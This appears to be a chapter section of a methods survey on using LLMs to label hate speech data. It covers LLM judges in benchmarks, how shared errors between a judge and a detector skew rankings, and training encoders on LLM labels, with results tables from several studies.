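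An encoder's weights fit in a file of at most 1.6 GB, which a researcher can publish with the threshold and the code. Anyone can then label the same texts again, or new ones, with the same classifier. The training data and instructions alone aren't enough, because retraining from a different random start gives a slightly different model. LLMs with downloadable weights, which made up 16 of the 18 in the study, offer the same advantage, though a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 GB. A trained classifier that runs only as a hosted service, like the Perspective API, lacks this advantage, as does a hosted LLM.

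If a hosted model disappears during a project, publishing its labels still lets others repeat the analysis of the old texts. For new texts, the researcher can switch to another model and correct its errors with a new random sample labelled by humans, so the two models don't need to have the same biases.

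## Benchmarks and training data labelled by language models

Researchers who correct an LLM's labels with a human-labelled sample still treat the human labels as the reference. Skorski and Landowska counted an LLM as one annotator among several. Other projects take all their reference labels from an LLM, either to score classifiers in a benchmark or to train a small encoder.

### GPT-5-mini as the judge

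HateBench (2025) tests hate speech detectors on 7,838 texts about 34 identity groups, such as Muslims, refugees and women. LLMs wrote the texts and people labelled them. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the benchmark with nine LLMs, three of them new. (This is a different Becker from the one who led the moralization study.) They collected 16,524 responses, too many for them to label by hand.

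GPT-5-mini labelled the responses instead. Its prompt contained the United Nations definition of hate speech, a warning that profanity isn't necessarily hate, and examples of the three possible answers: "hate", "non-hate" and, for refusals, "not applicable". When the model answered anything else, one of the researchers chose the label. Without the refusals, the new benchmark has 5,054 hateful and 5,899 non-hateful texts.

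Becker and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini's labels with the human labels on the original HateBench texts and found that they matched 86.4% of the time. GPT-5-mini labelled 748 harmless texts hateful and 270 hateful texts harmless. They also labelled 900 of the new responses by hand, 100 from each LLM, and agreed with GPT-5-mini on 87.6%. That figure includes refusals, which are easy to recognise. They agreed with 78.5% of GPT-5-mini's hateful labels, so more than a fifth of the texts labelled hateful in the new benchmark are probably harmless by human standards.

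They then ran the detectors on both sets of texts. The first two in the table are commercial services, and the rest are fine-tuned encoders:

| F1 | Original texts, human labels | New texts, GPT-5-mini's labels |
|---|---|---|
| omni-Moderation (OpenAI) | 0.838 | 0.891 |
| Perspective API (Google) | 0.819 | 0.835 |
| TweetHate | 0.844 | 0.824 |
| LFTW | 0.818 | 0.816 |
| Detoxify, "unbiased" version | 0.811 | 0.814 |
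| Detoxify, original version | 0.802 | 0.809 |
| HSBERT | 0.793 | 0.795 |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.722 | 0.725 |

OpenAI's moderation tool gained 0.05 and took first place, while no other detector's score changed by more than about 0.02. Becker and colleagues suspect the tool did so well because OpenAI also made the judge. A company might train both products on the same labelled examples or write both sets of guidelines from the same policy. Both products would then draw the line between rude and hateful in the same place, which would raise the tool's score without making it more accurate.

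### How shared errors change a ranking

Suppose people have labelled 100 texts, and an LLM judge gets 15 of them wrong. Detector A also gets 15 wrong, including 12 that the judge got wrong. On a yes-or-no question, two classifiers that are both wrong give the same answer, so A and the judge disagree on only 6 texts. Detector B gets only 12 wrong, but it shares just 2 of those errors with the judge.

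| | Agrees with people | Agrees with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 85% | – |
| Detector A | 85% | 94% |
| Detector B | 88% | 77% |

In general, for 100 texts,

agreement = 100 − (one classifier's errors + the other's errors − 2 × shared errors)

A and the judge agree with each other more than either agrees with people, and a benchmark that uses the judge's labels ranks the worse detector first by a wide margin. If A's errors had been independent of the judge's, the better detector would still have ranked first.

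The HateBench results look much like this example. F1 stays the same if the classifier and the reference swap places, so it can measure agreement. GPT-5-mini's F1 against human labels was 0.865 on the original texts and 0.846 on the 900 new responses. OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.838 against human labels but 0.891 against GPT-5-mini's labels.

This fits a shared convention but doesn't prove one, because the texts changed along with the labels. The new benchmark includes 1,330 harmless texts and no hateful ones from three OpenAI models, and OpenAI's tool may be good at recognising such text as harmless. Becker and colleagues could separate the two explanations by scoring every detector against the labels GPT-5-mini already gave the original 7,838 texts and checking whether OpenAI's tool still moves ahead. Repeating the test with a judge from another company would show whether the advantage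 depends on the judge and the detector having the same maker.

### Why an encoder inherits some errors and not others

An LLM can also label thousands of texts to train an encoder, which then labels the rest. This makes both the training labels and the later classification cheap. Under the cost assumptions used earlier for tweets, Fable 5.2 would label 25,000 tweets for $100, and training an encoder and running it on a million tweets would add $20. The total would be $120, compared with $4,000 for labelling the whole million with Fable 5.2. With Haiku 5.5, the saving is much smaller, because the total would be about $21 instead of $50.

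Fine-tuning moves the encoder's score for a given kind of text towards the share of such texts that have a positive label. If the LLM wrongly flags a random 20% of harmless posts that call for stricter border controls, the encoder's score for such posts settles near 0.2. That is below a threshold of 0.5, so the encoder labels all of them correctly and does better on these posts than the LLM it learned from.

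If the LLM flags 80% of these posts because it treats almost any demand for border controls as hostility, the score settles near 0.8 and the encoder flags them all. More training texts would only bring the score closer to 0.8. The LLM's errors don't have to be random to average out, but they must not follow a pattern that the encoder can learn from the text.

Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, write the encoder's expected error as approximately a sum:

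error ≈ distance from the correct labels to the LLM's labels + distance from the LLM's labels to the encoder's predictions

More training data shrinks only the last term. To compare the effects of human and LLM labels, RoBERTa was trained on human labels and on labels from two small LLMs, Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. On film reviews, macro-F1 was 0.94 with human labels and 0.93 with either LLM's. On political manifestos, it fell from 0.79 with human labels to 0.61 with the 7B model's and 0.42 with the 3B model's. Results also became less stable across training runs. Over five runs, RoBERTa gave 82% of the manifesto texts the same label every time when trained on human labels, compared with 30% when trained on the 7B model's.

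### GPT-5.2's labels against crowdworkers' labels

Stronger LLMs do much better. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues trained four encoders to detect hostility towards immigrants in German comments on political parties' TikTok videos. Six crowdworkers labelled 3,800 comments for training, one person per comment. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, an open-weight LLM with 122 billion parameters, labelled the same comments and about 21,000 more. The test set was 1,020 comments, each labelled by the majority vote of three or six people.

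| Training labels | Macro-F1, average of four encoders | Cost of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3,800 from people | 0.732 | $316 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | 0.739 | $4 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | 0.750 | $28 |
| 3,800 from Qwen3.5 | 0.710 | Run on the researchers' own hardware |
| 24,774 from Qwen3.5 | 0.735 | Run on the researchers' own hardware |

Three encoders did better when trained on the larger set of GPT-5.2 labels than on human labels, and one did worse. The average gain was small, but the GPT-5.2 labels cost about a tenth as much as the human labels.

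Inconsistent human training labels help explain this result. In the main round, the six crowdworkers flagged between 16% and 37% of the comments they read, so a comment's label depended heavily on who had read it. Having three people label each comment would have given cleaner labels but tripled the price. The researchers also used an earlier round of GPT-5.2's labels to find enough hostile comments for people to label. This might favour GPT-5.2, but Qwen3.5 had no such role and its larger set still matched the human labels.

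The prompt also affected the labels. The crowdworkers and the LLMs answered two questions: whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrays these groups negatively. When GPT-5.2 got a single question instead, it flagged 30% of the comments rather than 22%, and encoders trained on 3,800 of those labels did worse. Hakimi and colleagues attribute the difference to splitting the task into two questions. But the single-question prompt also defined anti-immigrant comments more broadly, to include opposition to immigration policy and "calls for stricter borders", so the definition could account for much of the difference.

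Some systematic errors remained with both prompts. On comments about border control, GPT-5.2's flagging rate was 49 percentage points higher than people's, and Qwen3.5's was 55 points higher. Few of the comments were about border control, so this hardly affected the overall scores, but it could matter a lot to someone studying the border debate.

Encoders trained on the LLMs' labels also made a larger share of their errors with high confidence. When encoders were trained on human labels, 2 to 14% of their errors had a confidence above 0.9. The range was 11 to 30% with the larger set of labels from GPT-5.2 and 21 to 39% with Qwen3.5's. Consistent labels would have this effect because they don't show which comments are disputed. The larger training sets may also have contributed. Moderators who review only low-confidence cases would see fewer of the errors.

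### PersonaHate, where LLMs also write the texts

In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used LLMs to write the training texts as well as to label them. They asked eight LLMs to write short monologues for 2,285 fictional characters, with each monologue giving a positive or negative view of one of 34 identity groups. Some character descriptions came from a general collection, and others from hateful posts on the forum 4chan.

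Six models then classified each of the 791,283 usable texts: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 2 9B and two moderation tools, from OpenAI and Meta. A text was labelled as hate if at least four models classified it that way. Four of the six had also generated some of the texts. Zhang and colleagues took a balanced training set of 67,452 texts from the labelled data.

Three people checked 400 of the labels, and their majority agreed with the six models on 87%. Where all three people agreed, the models matched them on 276 of 281 texts. By subtraction, the models matched the majority on only about 60% of the other 119 texts, where people were split. The models' votes are therefore reliable for clear cases but only slightly better than chance for contested ones.

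The tests of the finished detectors used labels from people. HateXplain and Davidson contain social media posts that annotators had sorted into hateful, offensive and neither, and Zhang and colleagues removed the offensive ones. MHS has posts that people had rated for severity. The fourth set is the original HateBench, with its LLM-written texts and human labels. These are some of the F1 scores:

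| Model | HateXplain | Davidson | MHS | HateBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, trained on PersonaHate | 0.713 | 0.788 | 0.709 | 0.889 | 0.775 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa, trained on 13 hate speech datasets | 0.717 | 0.908 | 0.688 | 0.827 | 0.785 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, prompted | 0.816 | 0.781 | 0.658 | 0.890 | 0.786 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 0.793 | 0.804 | 0.701 | 0.892 | 0.797 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prompted | 0.791 | 0.839 | 0.723 | 0.891 | 0.811 |

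DeBERTa saw no human-written posts during this training, yet it comes within about 0.01 of Claude Opus 4.6 on average and processed texts 96 times as fast in the researchers' setup. However, Opus was not the strongest prompted model tested, and the two differ by 0.10 on HateXplain. DeBERTa does best on HateBench, which most resembles its training data because both contain LLM-written texts about the same 34 groups. On the three human-written sets, it averages 0.737, compared with 0.771 for Cardiff-RoBERTa, though Cardiff-RoBERTa's training data may include some of the test posts.

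Zhang and colleagues also trained existing detectors further on PersonaHate and report that this improves detection of both LLM-written and human-written hate. For the two strongest encoders, however, the gain came entirely from HateBench. Cardiff-RoBERTa's overall average rose from 0.785 to 0.790, but its average on the human-written sets fell from 0.771 to 0.763. LFTW's overall average rose from 0.752 to 0.773, while its average on the human-written sets stayed at 0.738.

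On HateXplain, the six models' combined vote scored 0.821, while DeBERTa, trained on their votes, scored 0.713. The comparison slightly favours the vote, because the researchers had used HateXplain to choose the four-vote rule. Most of the gap probably comes from the artificial training texts, but the study didn't test this by training an encoder on real posts labelled by the same six models.

### Adding a few hundred human labels

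Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026), in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, did use an LLM to label real posts. They took a BERT trained on one hate speech dataset and adapted it to another, in six combinations of Davidson, HateXplain and a third dataset, HatEval. Llama 3 8B labelled posts from the new dataset, and BERT trained on the labels it was confident about. The researchers then added human labels for randomly chosen posts. The table shows average AUC against human labels:

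| Human labels from the new dataset | BERT without Llama's labels | BERT with Llama's labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.672 | 0.861 |
| 200 | 0.765 | 0.865 |
| 1,000 | 0.852 | 0.882 |
| 2,000 | 0.891 | 0.899 |

Llama itself scored 0.874. Its labels were worth a great deal when human ones were scarce, but added almost nothing to 2,000 of them.

On HateXplain, 35% of the labels that Llama was confident about contradicted the human labels, and 99% of these disagreements were false positives. Some may be defensible, because the researchers counted posts without a majority label as not hateful. BERT still reached an AUC of almost 0.85 after training only on Llama's confident labels. AUC doesn't fall if over-flagging raises every post's score but hateful posts still rank highest. Setting a threshold for removing posts would still require human labels.

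Human labels corrected more errors when Shubeli and colleagues chose posts on which BERT and Llama disagreed. Llama's label was wrong for 40% of these posts, compared with 26% of randomly chosen posts, but choosing posts this way barely changed average AUC. The human labels also did not always help BERT overtake Llama. On HatEval's official test set, which differs from the posts used for training, BERT had an AUC of only 0.66 to 0.68 after 2,000 human labels, while Llama scored 0.76.
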